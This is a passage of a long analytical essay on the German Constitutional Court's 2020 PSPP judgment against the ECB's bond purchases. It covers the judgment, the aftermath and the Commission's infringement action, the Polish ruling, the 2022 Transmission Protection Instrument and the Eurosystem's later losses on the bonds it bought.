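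The German judges accepted that the Court of Justice has the primary task of interpreting EU law and is allowed a margin of error. They must follow a ruling based on recognised legal methods even if there are weighty arguments against it. They may refuse only if the ruling is "simply not comprehensible" and therefore objectively arbitrary. The German word translated as "comprehensible", *nachvollziehbar*, describes reasoning that another person can follow.

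Seven of the eight judges thought the *Weiss* ruling failed this test. The Court of Justice had acknowledged that the PSPP affected government finances and commercial banks, but treated these effects as irrelevant to whether the programme was monetary policy. It then ignored most of them when it examined proportionality. In the German judges' view, it had left out the central part of the test, comparing the good a measure does with the harm it causes.

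The judges also objected to giving the ECB broad discretion while reviewing its decisions only for manifest errors. Under such a review, the bank could conduct economic policy as long as it stated an inflation aim and used an instrument listed in the Statute. It could then gradually extend its own powers, although the treaties reserve decisions about those powers to the member states. Allowing the ECB to conduct economic policy would require a treaty amendment, and the German legislature would have to take part in it.

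Finally, the judges said that the Court of Justice considers the actual effects of a measure in almost every other field of EU law. For example, a national rule that applies equally to everyone can still count as discrimination if it mainly harms one group. The judges saw no explanation for treating monetary policy differently. They concluded that the Court of Justice had exceeded its judicial mandate and that this part of its ruling did not bind anyone in Germany.

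### The effects that the ECB had to weigh

The judges next examined the PSPP themselves. They had some doubts about whether it worked but accepted its aim and its suitability. They objected that the ECB's decisions stated only that inflation was below target and no milder measure was available. The decisions contained no forecast of the programme's economic effects and no assessment of whether the expected rise in inflation justified those effects. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), summarises the effects the judges had in mind.

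Governments could borrow on better terms, which might lead them to abandon reforms or efforts to reduce their deficits. Commercial banks could sell risky government bonds to the Eurosystem, which improved the banks' finances. Savers earned less, and private pensions produced lower returns. House prices were rising, particularly in large cities, and were perhaps already close to a bubble. Cheap credit also kept companies in business that would otherwise have failed.

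The last effect was on the bank's own independence. As the programme grew, the Eurosystem might become unable to end it without endangering the monetary union, and would then depend on the governments whose bonds it held. The judges thought a larger and longer programme required more careful weighing, and this one had reached €2 trillion.

The German court held that the ECB had exceeded its powers by failing to assess and explain the programme's proportionality. Because the ECB had not shown its reasoning, the judges said they could not yet tell whether the programme's harm outweighed its benefit. The ECB could still correct this failure with a new decision.

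### Why there was no breach of the monetary financing ban

The complainants lost on the issue that had dominated the OMT dispute, although the German judges also had considerable concerns about this part of the *Weiss* ruling. In *Gauweiler*, the Court of Justice had treated it as a safeguard that the ECB would not announce its purchases in advance. In *Weiss*, it accepted that the bank published the monthly volume, the division between countries and the expected duration, because this information made the programme more effective.

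The blackout period also troubled the German judges. The Court of Justice knew only that it lasted days rather than weeks, and had not asked for the further information the ECB had offered. Experts at the hearing said traders assumed it lasted five to 14 days. The judges saw no reason to keep past periods secret, since courts needed that information to check whether the central banks had observed them. They also noted that the Eurosystem had hardly sold any bonds before maturity. If it never sold them and kept replacing those that matured, it would become a permanent source of finance for governments.

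The judges nevertheless found no manifest breach, mainly because of the 33 per cent limit and the division by capital shares. An investor could not be sure of reselling a particular bond to the Eurosystem, and the ECB could not direct purchases towards a struggling government. These findings made the two rules constitutionally important in Germany, although the ECB had chosen them itself. The judges added that the central banks could not later decide to share losses on all the bonds. With more than €2 trillion at stake, such a change could force Germany to provide new capital for the Bundesbank and would violate the Bundestag's control of the budget.

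### What the court ordered

The government and the Bundestag had to take steps to ensure that the ECB assessed the PSPP's proportionality. They also had to keep monitoring the programme.

The Bundesbank had three months to coordinate with the rest of the Eurosystem. After that, it could buy no more bonds under the PSPP unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision showing, "in a comprehensible and substantiated manner", that the programme's aims were not disproportionate to its economic and fiscal effects. Without such a decision, the Bundesbank would also have to sell the bonds it already held, under a possibly long-term strategy agreed with the Eurosystem. The ruling did not cover the ECB's measures against the coronavirus crisis.

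Mayer (2020), in *The Ultra Vires Ruling*, points out that the order to the Bundesbank appears only in the court's reasons. The formal ruling merely declares that the government and the Bundestag violated the complainants' rights.

### One test with two results

German law divides proportionality into three questions. Suppose a city limits traffic to 10 kilometres an hour on every road. The limit is suitable if it reduces deaths, and necessary if no milder rule would save as many lives. A limit that meets both conditions is still disproportionate if the lives saved do not justify the time everybody loses.

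| Issue | Court of Justice, 2018 | German court, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What the test is for | Limiting how the ECB uses its monetary powers | Also deciding where those powers end |
| Suitable? | No manifest error | Yes, despite some doubts |
| Necessary? | Nothing milder would clearly have worked as well | Unclear which burdens the ECB had compared |
| Benefits and side effects | The ECB weighed them; only financial losses discussed | The ECB must identify and weigh effects on public debt, banks, savers, house prices and weak firms |
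| Evidence | Decisions, press conferences, meeting accounts and studies | No sign of weighing in any public statement |
| Result | Valid | Ultra vires without a reasoned assessment |

The courts agreed that the purchases could raise inflation, but disagreed about how much harm a central bank must consider when making them and who must show that it has considered that harm.

The two courts also disagreed about what the ECB's publications showed. The Court of Justice had found, from the published accounts of the Governing Council's meetings, that the bank took side effects into account, including possible effects on governments' budget decisions. The German judgment quotes this passage in full but later states that nothing the ECB published even hints at such a weighing, without explaining why the accounts were not enough. The German judges could reasonably have argued that mentioning a side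 effect is different from weighing it, but they did not go through the documents to show this.

### Independence as a reason for strict limits

The German judges repeated their argument from the OMT dispute that an independent bank needs strict review, because it could otherwise decide how far its own mandate extends. They added that if national courts never examined an EU body's powers, the EU institutions would have the last word even when their reading of the treaties amounted to an amendment.

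In their view, the bank's independence protects its decisions about how to use its powers but does not entitle it to decide what those powers are. A vague mandate also endangers that independence, because governments and interest groups will put more pressure on a bank that can do more for them.

The case for close review does not settle which court should carry it out, and the German court is also difficult to correct. It bases the voters' right partly on Article 79(3), which no majority in the Bundestag can amend. The German legislature therefore cannot remove that right, just as no single legislature can overrule the ECB. Parliament can remedy a particular breach by agreeing to a treaty change that gives the EU the missing power, but only if the other member states also agree.

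### Whether the court misused proportionality

Most of the reactions Mayer surveyed were critical, and he counted 35 contributions to a single legal blog in the first month after the judgment. The former constitutional judges Dieter Grimm and Paul Kirchhof defended their colleagues, and several sitting judges explained the ruling to the press, which is unusual in Germany. The one judge who voted against the ruling did not publish a dissent, and their identity remains unknown.

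The critics have a strong argument based on the treaty text. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the principle of conferral governs the limits of the EU's powers, and proportionality governs their use. On this reading, a court first decides whether buying bonds is monetary policy and then whether the ECB went too far. The German judges used proportionality for both questions. The result is odd, because a monetary measure falls outside the bank's powers if the assessment is missing, and a well-documented assessment can bring it back within them. In Mayer's summary of the ruling, the PSPP counts as monetary policy if the ECB deals neatly with the effects that the German court listed.

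The German judges could partly answer this objection, because the Court of Justice had itself refused to separate monetary and economic policy completely and had relied on proportionality to keep the ECB within bounds. If the boundary between the two is loose, the proportionality review must be rigorous. That justifies asking the ECB for better reasons, but it hardly shows that giving poor ones takes the bank outside monetary policy altogether.

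According to *Discours de la méthode* (2020), a German lawyer's review of the judgment, the German judges never asked whether EU law requires the ECB to set out such a weighing in full when it gives reasons for a decision. The Court of Justice had ruled that a measure of general application must make its essential aim clear but need not explain every technical choice. The German judges discussed the duty to give reasons when they examined the blackout period, but they did not say why the duty should cover a full account of effects on savings and house prices.

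The charge of arbitrariness also fits badly with the judgment's own survey of EU case law. The German judges acknowledge there that the Court of Justice generally does not carry out the third part of the German test, and often looks only for measures that are manifestly inappropriate. They later concede that limited review combined with broad discretion may well match the Court of Justice's case law in other fields. Many of their examples of stricter review concern national rules that restrict trade or discriminate, rather than complex choices by an EU institution. The Court of Justice said little about side effects in *Weiss*, but it followed a familiar method, and by the German court's own standard that should have been enough to make the ruling binding.

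A further difficulty is that the treaty ranks price stability above the ECB's other objectives. The German judges criticised the bank for pursuing its inflation aim "unconditionally", but if it accepted inflation far below its target to protect savers, it could be neglecting its main task. This objection is less serious if the ECB must weigh such effects only when deciding how fast and by what method to pursue its target. The bank chose that target itself and aims to reach it over the medium term, so it has some freedom to buy fewer bonds and take longer.

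Even then, economists can estimate the effects of bond purchases but cannot say how much a pensioner's loss should count against another person's job. Suppose the purchases lower interest rates by half a percentage point. A couple with €20,000 in savings and a variable-rate mortgage of €200,000 loses €100 a year in interest on their savings and saves €1,000 on their mortgage. A pensioner with the same savings and no debts only loses the €100. Someone who keeps a job because firms invest more gains far more than the couple. The German judges said it was not for them to decide how much weight each concern deserved. They left that decision to the ECB, which has no more authority from voters to make it than the court does.

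### One state's court and a common central bank

On 8 May 2020 the Court of Justice replied that it alone can declare that an EU institution has breached EU law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*. The German judges had acknowledged that separate national rulings could endanger the uniform application of EU law, but argued that they had avoided this by asking the Court of Justice first and intervening only in an extreme case.

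The German judges had shown restraint by waiting 27 years to make such a finding, but every other constitutional court could use the same reasoning. A Portuguese court could hold that the ECB had neglected unemployment by buying too few bonds, while the German court held that it had neglected savers by buying too many. The Governing Council could not satisfy both, because it sets one policy for the whole euro area.

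The German court formally gave orders only to German bodies, but an order to the Bundesbank affects the whole programme, which relied on it for the largest share of national purchases. Because the Statute obliges the Bundesbank to follow the ECB's instructions, the Bundesbank would have had to disobey either the court or the ECB if the three months had passed without a new decision.

Mayer goes further and argues that the German judgment itself appears to be ultra vires. He recalls the warning in Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff's 2014 dissent that a court trying to protect the rule of law may exceed its own powers. In his view, the judges had to reject the *Weiss* ruling before they could apply their own idea of proportionality. His criticism of how they treated *Weiss* is persuasive, because they departed from their own test of arbitrariness. It is less persuasive as an argument that a national court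 may never refuse to follow the Court of Justice, since the member states conferred limited powers on that court too.

### Asking the government to press the bank

Under Article 130, governments promise not to try to influence members of the ECB's decision-making bodies. But the German court told the government and the Bundestag to make their legal view clear to the ECB, or to take other steps to restore compliance with the treaties. The court dealt with the conflict in one sentence, saying that this duty was compatible with the independence of the ECB and the Bundesbank, as it had already decided in an earlier case.

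Asking the ECB for reasons is milder than instructing it. The Court of Justice held in the anti-fraud office case that the ECB's independence does not exempt it from every rule of EU law. A government that asks the bank to respect proportionality is also not telling it what interest rate to set. Like other governments, Germany could have challenged the ECB openly by suing it in the Court of Justice within two months of a decision, and nobody would have regarded the lawsuit as improper influence.

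In such a lawsuit, however, the Court of Justice decides who is right. Here the German government had to press for a particular assessment after that court had already found the programme lawful, and the Bundesbank would withdraw if the result was inadequate. The judgment did not say who would decide whether the ECB's reasons were good enough. *Successful constitutional complaint against the public sector purchase program (PSPP)*, by the German campaign group Bündnis Bürgerwille, argued that the ECB could no longer judge this for itself and would have to convince the government and the Bundestag so thoroughly that they need not fear another defeat in court. If that reading is correct, elected politicians in one country would judge the quality of a monetary decision, which is hard to reconcile with Article 130.

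### Whose voters count

In 1993 the court reasoned that EU power draws its legitimacy mainly from national parliaments. In 2020 it applied this idea to a policy for 19 euro countries, asking whether German voters had consented to it. An unemployed Greek or a Spanish homeowner also had an interest in the outcome but no say in the case.

Feichtner (2020), in *The German Constitutional Court's PSPP Judgment*, finds it hard to see a defence of democracy in an order that makes the German government press the ECB over German savings accounts. She notes that the programme also helped structurally disadvantaged member states. The judgment's list of effects emphasises the interests of savers and creditors, though it is not limited to Germans. It does not mention employment, although the judges said the list was incomplete. All the experts at the hearing came from German institutions, partly because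 the ECB did not attend.

Feichtner compares the judgment with events in 1924, after hyperinflation had wiped out the value of old debts in Germany. Judges appealed to a higher moral law and announced that they would not obey a law forbidding them to revalue mortgages. Their refusal helped creditors at the expense of debtors whom the legislature wanted to relieve. The legal scholar Helmut Ridder later cited this as an example of courts obstructing democracy in the name of the rule of law. The comparison is rather harsh, because the judges of 2020 relied on a written constitution and did not defy a statute. But Feichtner rightly points out that the German court can enforce the limits on EU power even when the elected parliament agrees with what the EU body has done. Neither the Bundestag nor the government had objected to the PSPP, and the government had asked the judges to reject the complaints.

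The judges could reply that they protect German voters because no other court will, and that other constitutional courts may protect their own citizens. That argument works for powers that each state exercises separately, but it does not work well for a shared currency, because protecting one electorate's consent can change the policy for all the others.

Feichtner also reads the judgment more favourably, arguing that if the ECB had to state publicly who gains and who loses from its purchases, monetary policy would look less purely technical and citizens in every euro country could argue about its choices. This is probably the judgment's most useful contribution, and the Court of Justice could have required the same disclosure for the whole euro area in 2018. Disclosure would still not give voters or parliaments power to change the ECB's decision.

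## After the PSPP judgment: compliance, the action against Germany and later rulings

The German Constitutional Court's judgment of 5 May 2020 gave the Bundesbank three months to obtain a reasoned assessment of the PSPP or leave the programme. The ECB could easily have written one, but it did not accept that a German court could demand one. By early July the German government and the Bundestag had declared themselves satisfied, although the ECB had not reduced its purchases or addressed any decision to the German court.

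On the day of the judgment, the ECB (2020) took note of it and recalled that the Court of Justice had found the bank to be acting within its mandate. A few days later Isabel Schnabel, a member of the Executive Board, said that the bank would continue the programme and that the Court of Justice had exclusive jurisdiction over it, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2020) reported. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statement Following The Judgment Of The German Constitutional Court* (2020) said that a national court must follow the Court of Justice's answers to its questions when it decides the case. Böttner's *The First Ever Ultra Vires Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court* (2021) quotes the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, as saying that the final word on EU law "is always spoken in Luxembourg", where the Court of Justice sits.

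The Bundesbank's president sits on the ECB's Governing Council, so the Bundesbank could ask the Council, through him, to explain why it considered the PSPP proportionate. The ECB could answer a request from one of the Council's own members without accepting the German court's authority.

### The June 2020 assessment

The Governing Council met on 3 and 4 June, mainly to respond to the pandemic. It enlarged its pandemic emergency purchase programme (PEPP) by €600 billion to €1,350 billion. It also decided to continue its older asset purchases, including the PSPP, at €20 billion a month and to keep replacing bonds that matured. The text of these last two decisions does not mention proportionality. The proportionality assessment appears in the account of the meeting, which the ECB published on 25 June. That passage does not mention the German court, and it describes the discussion as preparation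 for a review of the bank's strategy and as a fuller explanation for the public.

According to the account, assessing proportionality means comparing how much a measure contributes to price stability with its unintended side effects, and checking whether another measure would work as well with a better balance between the two. The Council concluded from economic research that the purchases had lowered interest rates, increased bank lending and raised growth and inflation. It then listed the problems that low interest rates can cause: excessive risk-taking, lower bank profits, loans to inefficient firms and poor returns for savers and insurers.

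The Council gave two reasons for not blaming the PSPP for all of this. First, interest rates had been falling for three decades because ageing populations and slow productivity growth had lowered the "natural" rate, which neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. On this reasoning, if savings accounts used to pay 3 per cent and now pay nothing, but the natural rate has fallen by 2 percentage points, monetary policy accounts for only the remaining point. Second, the right comparison is with an economy in which the ECB had bought no bonds. Savers would then have earned more interest, but some would have lost their jobs.

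The account also records concerns, including that markets might stop disciplining governments if the Eurosystem became the main holder of their bonds. Members weighed the side effects differently but broadly agreed that the benefits had clearly outweighed them so far. They added that this balance could change over time and that the bank should keep checking it.

This covers most of the effects on the German court's list, though not house prices. It includes no figures for the benefits or costs, so a reader can see which effects the Council considered but cannot check how it reached its conclusion. It still explains much more than the decisions the German judges had criticised.

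### Who saw the confidential documents

On 24 June the Governing Council allowed the Bundesbank to give the German government confidential documents on its deliberations since the start of the PSPP. The government could pass them on to the Bundestag if it kept them secure. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021), the finance ministry received the documents on 26 June and forwarded eight of them to the Bundestag's president the same day, with a letter concluding that the ECB had met the court's requirements.

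| Who | Access |
|---|---|
| Finance ministry | Documents from the Bundesbank, with a few passages blacked out by the ECB |
| Members of the Bundestag | The documents forwarded by the ministry, in the parliament's secret records office from 27 June; several declassified on 29 June |
| Complainants | No access to the classified documents |
| General public | The published account of the June meeting |

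On 2 July the Bundestag resolved that the ECB had met the requirements. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted in favour with the Greens and the liberal FDP, the AfD voted against and Die Linke abstained. Four members of the FDP and the Christian Democrats disagreed with their own parties, complaining that the documents were in English, were partly classified and did not satisfy the judgment. On 3 August the Bundesbank told one of the complainants by letter that it would stay in the programme. It added that it could neither share nor quote three documents that the ECB had classified.

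The secrecy fits poorly with the 2020 judgment, which was based on each voter's right to influence public power. Members of parliament could not use classified passages in a public debate, so voters had to take their word that the ECB's reasoning was adequate. The secrecy can be defended on the grounds that voters elect members to examine such papers for them, and that central banks need some confidentiality to discuss policy frankly.

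### Why the German court refused to go further

In August 2020 two of the successful complainants returned to court. Bernd Lucke's group wanted to see the classified documents. Peter Gauweiler wanted the government and the Bundestag to keep pressing the ECB for a new, public decision, and he wanted the Bundesbank to leave the programme and sell its bonds in the meantime.

The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed both applications for an order enforcing the PSPP judgment on 29 April 2021. It held that it may use such orders to enforce its judgments, but not to review what public bodies did after a judgment. Anyone who objects to those later steps has to bring a new case. The court recognised an exception if a public body does nothing, or so little that it amounts to nothing.

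The judges added that the applications would have failed anyway, because the Bundestag had held hearings and debates and the ECB had discussed proportionality. They acknowledged that there were no detailed records of the government's contacts with the ECB. The ministry had reached its favourable conclusion only two days after the ECB allowed the documents to be shared, but the judges found it plausible that the ministry had been reviewing the matter for weeks. They expressly left open whether the ECB's assessment met the legal requirements in every respect.

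The court found only that the response to its judgment was not manifestly inadequate, so Böttner goes further than the order when he writes that the court found the judgment had been complied with. In 2020 the judges had criticised the Court of Justice for looking only for manifest errors, and a year later they applied a similarly lenient standard themselves. They had a reason to do so, since they were now reviewing how German politicians had carried out a duty that left them considerable freedom. In practice, though, no court examined the quality of the June assessment.

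Lucke (2021), in *The Alliance of Citizens' Will regrets the decision*, called it incomprehensible that the harmful effects of the ECB's policy had to remain secret. The judges had said that the 2020 judgment imposed no duty to show complainants the documents. It was unresolved whether complainants had a right to see them under German or EU law, and settling this might have required another reference to the Court of Justice.

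### The Commission's action against Germany

On 9 June 2021, six weeks after the order, the European Commission began an infringement procedure against Germany over the 2020 judgment. Under Article 258 TFEU, the Commission first sends the member state a letter of formal notice. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission issues a reasoned opinion and can then sue the state in the Court of Justice.

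The Commission argued that Germany had violated four principles of EU law. Primacy means that EU law prevails over conflicting national law. Autonomy means that EU law is a legal order of its own, whose meaning does not depend on national law. Effectiveness requires EU law to work in practice, and uniform application requires it to mean the same in every member state. According to a Reuters report by Kraemer, Siebelt and Chambers, the Commission was worried about the effect of the German ruling in Poland and Hungary, where the rule of law was already under strain.

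A state is responsible for its courts as well as its government, and the Court of Justice had already ruled against Italy, Spain and France in similar proceedings. But the German government cannot tell its constitutional court how to decide, so Böttner doubted it could remedy the breach. He also thought a lawsuit would not help the relationship between the two courts, since the Court of Justice would be judging a dispute about its own authority.

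Germany replied on 3 August, according to Wachowiec (2022), in *(Follow-up) Infringement action concerning German Constitutional Court's PSPP judgment*. It called the case unfounded, maintained that its courts had acted in accordance with EU law, and proposed a dialogue between the Court of Justice and national constitutional courts, as Kraemer and colleagues reported. The Commission nevertheless found enough in the reply to close the case on 2 December. The European Commission's *December infringements package* (2021) gives three reasons:

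1. Germany formally recognised the four principles and the EU's common values, including the rule of law.
2. It accepted that the Court of Justice's decisions are final and binding, and that only that court can review whether EU acts are lawful. German courts could not do so through constitutional complaints.
3. The government promised to use all the means at its disposal to prevent another ultra vires finding.

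Giegerich (2021), in *All's well that ends well?*, called this "a complete disavowal of the PSPP judgment". He welcomed it, but pointed out that the government has few means of restraining the constitutional court. It can argue against an ultra vires finding in the court's proceedings, as it did before 2020, but cannot prevent one. The second assurance also settles less than it seems to, because the 2020 complaints succeeded only against the German government and parliament, and the assurances did not rule out further complaints of that kind.

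The Commission therefore obtained a clear statement it could cite against Poland and avoided a lawsuit that might have hardened the German judges' position. But it gave up the chance of a ruling on whether the German judgment had breached EU law.

### What the judgment changed at the ECB

In *Central Bank Independence*, Lustig (2026) argues that the ECB won because the German threat to take the Bundesbank out of the PSPP was not credible. Doing so could have amounted to leaving the Eurosystem, and he believes nobody in Germany was prepared to risk that. As a result, he writes, "the Germans blinked" and the ECB explained itself on its own terms.

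The purchases support this reading, since the ECB continued the PSPP at the same pace and greatly enlarged the PEPP within a month of the judgment. But Lustig exaggerates when he writes that a Bundesbank withdrawal was never an option, because the judgment ordered one unless the ECB provided reasons. He also mentions only the non-public documents, although the ECB published its main arguments. It is hard to know who gave way, because the court had asked for an explanation and received one.

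A reading more favourable to the judges is that they established a duty to give reasons, which the ECB has followed since. The bank's later documents partly support this. In its strategy statement of July 2021, the ECB committed to assessing proportionality and possible side effects when making monetary policy decisions, and it kept that commitment in its updated strategy of June 2025. When it created the TPI, its 2022 facility for buying the bonds of countries under market pressure, it required a finding of proportionality before any purchases.

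The German court's judgment probably made the ECB explain itself sooner and at greater length than it otherwise would have, but it was not the only cause. The bank had announced its strategy review in January 2020, more than three months before the judgment, and according to the Bundestag's resolution, the review was to cover the side effects of the bank's tools. In the Gauweiler case, the Court of Justice had also required the bank to explain its decisions.

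A duty to give reasons is also fairly easy to meet if nobody checks their quality. Bündnis Bürgerwille's *What remains of the "right to democracy"?* cites the economist Volker Wieland's worry that "only a long essay" might be enough. The 2021 and 2025 strategies commit the bank to considering side effects, but they do not specify how much harm would make it change its policy. The bank still decides which effects to include and how much weight to give each.

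Lustig's own research describes an effect that the June 2020 account left out. National central banks lend to one another within the Eurosystem at rates that he and his co-authors consider too low. They compared the banks' income with what it would have been without these loans, and estimated that between 2004 and 2023 Germany transferred a total of 10.9 per cent of its GDP to other countries, while Italy gained 5.7 per cent of its GDP and Spain 7.5 per cent. The estimates depend on what the lenders could otherwise have earned, so others may dispute them. But a full account of the winners and losers from bond purchases would have to consider such transfers, which no parliament approved.

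### Later rulings in Germany and Poland

In March 2021 complainants challenged the PEPP in the German Constitutional Court. Böttner notes that their case started from a stronger position than the monetary financing complaint had in 2020, because the PEPP relaxed or omitted some of the safeguards that had kept the PSPP from being ruled monetary financing. The looser rules let the ECB buy more of a country's bonds when its market came under pressure. The ECB still used countries' shares in its capital as a benchmark. The German government stated in September 2020 that the bank had properly assessed the programme's proportionality. The complaint was still pending when Böttner wrote in 2021.

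The German court did decide a case about joint EU borrowing. In 2020 EU leaders had agreed to borrow up to €750 billion, at 2018 prices, for a pandemic recovery fund called Next Generation EU. Complainants argued that the treaties did not allow the EU to borrow on this scale and that Germany might have to pay other states' share of the debt. In March 2021 the judges stopped Germany's president from signing the law that approved the plan. They lifted the block in April, when they rejected the application for a preliminary injunction (Federal Constitutional Court, *Unsuccessful application for preliminary injunction against promulgation of the domestic act*, 2021). After a first look, they did not consider a breach of the constitution's unchangeable core highly likely, and they found that a delay risked more harm than letting the law take effect.

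The judges rejected the complaints in their final judgment in December 2022. They had doubts about the legal basis but found no manifest breach, since the EU could borrow only a limited amount, for a limited time and a specific purpose. They did not refer the case to the Court of Justice, which they consider necessary only before declaring an EU act ultra vires. They kept their power of review but showed that they would not find a breach every time they had serious doubts about an EU act.

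Poland's Constitutional Tribunal went much further than the German court. In July and October 2021, it held that provisions of the EU treaties were incompatible with the Polish constitution, and it openly challenged the primacy of EU law. That December the Commission opened an infringement procedure, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches new infringement proceeding against Warsaw* (2021). This time it took the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Commission v Poland* (C-448/23) in December 2025 that Poland had breached EU law. The Court held that a national constitutional court may not decide on its own where the EU's powers end. It also found that the Polish tribunal was not an independent and impartial court because of irregular appointments.

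The finding about appointments in the Polish case does not apply to Germany, whose constitutional court is independent. The other finding applies in principle, because the German judges also claim the right to disregard a Court of Justice ruling that they consider ultra vires. They can point out that they rarely use this power and that they ask the Court of Justice first, but the reasoning in the Polish case does not allow a national court to reject the answer.

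Some lawyers have proposed a new court, or a mixed chamber of national and EU judges, to settle disputes about the EU's powers. Böttner doubts that national courts would cede final authority to such a body, since they have not ceded it to the Court of Justice. A new court would probably also need a treaty change.

As of late 2026, EU law and German constitutional law still conflict over who has the final say on an ECB decision. Under EU law, only the Court of Justice can declare the decision invalid, but the German Constitutional Court still claims the power to reject the Court of Justice's ruling in an extreme case. If it did so again, the Commission could cite the Polish ruling in a new action against Germany.

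## The 2022 bond-buying backstop, central bank losses and climate measures

Whichever court has the final say on the ECB's powers, the bank's Governing Council first decides what price stability requires. Since 2021 the Council has created a new facility for buying individual countries' bonds and has taken climate change into account in its operations. The bonds it bought earlier have produced large losses. Critics of all three doubt that the ECB's mandate still limits it when the bank itself decides what the mandate requires.

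### Buying bonds without a rescue programme

In July 2022 euro area inflation was close to 9 per cent, and Italy's spread had widened to more than 2 percentage points as investors prepared for higher interest rates. On 21 July the ECB's Governing Council raised rates by half a point, the first increase in 11 years, and announced the Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI), a facility for buying the bonds of a country whose spread the Council judges unwarranted.

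The ECB's *The Transmission Protection Instrument* (2022) gives the trigger as "unwarranted, disorderly market dynamics" that seriously threaten transmission. A country's borrowing costs must have risen by more than its own economic situation justifies. The Eurosystem could then buy its bonds from investors, mainly government bonds with one to ten years left to run, without a limit set in advance. It would offset the purchases so that they had no lasting effect on the size of its balance sheet. The country must also pursue sound policies, which the Governing Council assesses by four criteria:

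1. The country complies with the EU's fiscal rules. It is not in an excessive deficit procedure, which the EU opens against governments that borrow too much, or at least the EU has not found that it failed to act on the resulting recommendations.
2. It has no severe economic imbalances, judged in a similar way by the EU's procedure for these.
3. Its public debt is sustainable. The ECB combines its own analysis with those of the Commission, the ESM, the IMF and others.
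4. It keeps the commitments in its plan for the EU's pandemic recovery fund and follows the Commission's recommendations on its budget.

Other institutions therefore supply much of the evidence on whether a country is eligible. The Delors Centre pointed out that this gives the Commission and the finance ministers more leverage over governments, since a country that ignores the fiscal rules may lose the ECB's protection. But the criteria are only "an input" to the decision, and the ECB can adjust them to circumstances. According to BNP Paribas, the Governing Council decides on eligibility "in sovereignty".

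The Governing Council also decides whether a spread is unwarranted, and it has published no formula for this. Suppose a government announces large tax cuts and its spread rises from 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Part of the rise compensates investors for the extra debt, and part may come from funds that sell only because others are selling. If the Governing Council thinks the tax cuts explain one point, it can treat the remaining half point as unwarranted and buy bonds, but it cannot buy if it thinks they explain the whole rise. In the OMT dispute, the Bundesbank told the German judges that nobody could divide a spread in this way. Lustig makes the same objection to TPI in *Central Bank Independence*.

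TPI differs from OMT, the 2012 promise, mainly in who can stop it.

| | OMT, 2012 | TPI, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the country must do | Agree a programme or credit line with the ESM | Meet four criteria for its existing policies |
| Who can prevent purchases | The Governing Council, or the governments and parliaments that must approve ESM support | The Governing Council |
| Main maturities | One to three years | One to ten years |
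| Limit set in advance | None | None |
| When purchases stop | The aims are met or the country breaks its conditions | Transmission durably improves, or the tensions turn out to reflect the country's own situation |

The Transmission Protection Instrument lacks the veto that Outright Monetary Transactions gave elected politicians through the European Stability Mechanism. The ECB had a practical reason to omit it, since a panic can spread in days while a rescue takes weeks to negotiate. It would also be harsh to make a country accept a reform programme because investors had panicked for reasons unrelated to its policies. But these reasons apply only if the Governing Council can tell when a panic is unrelated to a country's policies, and no elected body checks its judgement.

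Isabel Schnabel of the ECB's Executive Board defended the facility in a lecture in London on 7 May 2026, *The quiet erosion of central bank independence* (Schnabel, 2026). She argued that a currency union is especially vulnerable to self-reinforcing sell-offs because investors can move from one member's bonds to another's. In her view, the announcement of TPI let the ECB raise rates as far as price stability required without splitting the euro area. She also thinks the eligibility criteria reduce the risk that governments will borrow carelessly. The ECB raised the rate it pays on reserves from −0.5 per cent in July 2022 to 4 per cent in September 2023 without a second debt crisis. Nobody can say how much TPI contributed to this, but the ECB might well have raised rates more slowly if it had expected each rise to start a run on Italian bonds.

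In *Lessons from Europe on the Limits of Central Bank Independence* (2026), Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics and a former member of the European Parliament, argues that the Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI) protects governments from the consequences of their choices even when the ECB buys nothing. He cites France, where the National Assembly in November 2025 suspended a reform that was raising the retirement age to 64, which reopened a gap in the pension system's finances. He argues that investors did not punish this as they otherwise would have, because they assume the ECB will not let the French spread rise beyond a certain point. That is plausible, but he does not estimate what France would have paid without TPI. He also says that TPI has no exit clause. It has no end date, but the ECB's terms do say when purchases would stop.

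Lustig adds that the ECB helped create the problem it now wants to solve. Spreads affect firms' borrowing costs partly because local banks own so many government bonds, and he writes that during the debt crisis the ECB gave banks in weaker countries cheap loans designed to help them buy those bonds. Like the German judges in 2014, he also objects that almost any rise in a spread can count as a threat to transmission.

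### How cheap bonds became expensive

The ECB's earlier bond purchases had a cost that received little attention while interest rates were low. The Eurosystem pays its policy rate on the reserves it creates to buy bonds. That rate can change every six weeks, but the interest on most of the bonds is fixed for years.

If the Bundesbank buys bonds yielding 0.5 per cent with €100 of new reserves, it earns €0.50 a year on the bonds. The interest it pays on the reserves depends on the policy rate.

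| Policy rate | Interest earned on the bonds | Interest paid on the reserves | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5% | €0.50 | −€0.50 (banks pay the Bundesbank) | €1.00 profit |
| 0% | €0.50 | €0 | €0.50 profit |
| 0.5% | €0.50 | €0.50 | €0 |
| 4% | €0.50 | €4.00 | €3.50 loss |

One year with the interest rate at 4 per cent cancels the profit from seven years at zero. The loss recurs every year until the rate falls or the bonds mature.

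If a pension fund still held the bonds, the German state would pay the fund €0.50 a year whatever happened to the policy rate. After the purchase, the state pays that €0.50 to its own central bank, which pays €4 to commercial banks. Garicano describes this as swapping ten-year fixed-rate debt for overnight variable-rate debt. Governments had issued long-term bonds partly to protect themselves from rising rates, and the purchases removed some of that protection, while the investors who sold at high prices kept their gains.

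The Bundesbank's accounts follow this pattern closely. According to its *Annual accounts for 2025*, its monetary policy bonds earned 0.58 per cent on average in 2025, while it paid 2.31 per cent on banks' deposits. The gap narrowed to 1.73 percentage points from 3.28 in 2024. Garicano compiled the following losses, which are before the use of provisions and reserves.

| Loss, € billion | 2023 | 2024 |
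|---|---|---|
| ECB | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Bundesbank | 21.6 | 19.8 |
| Banque de France | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Total | 41.9 | 45.6 |

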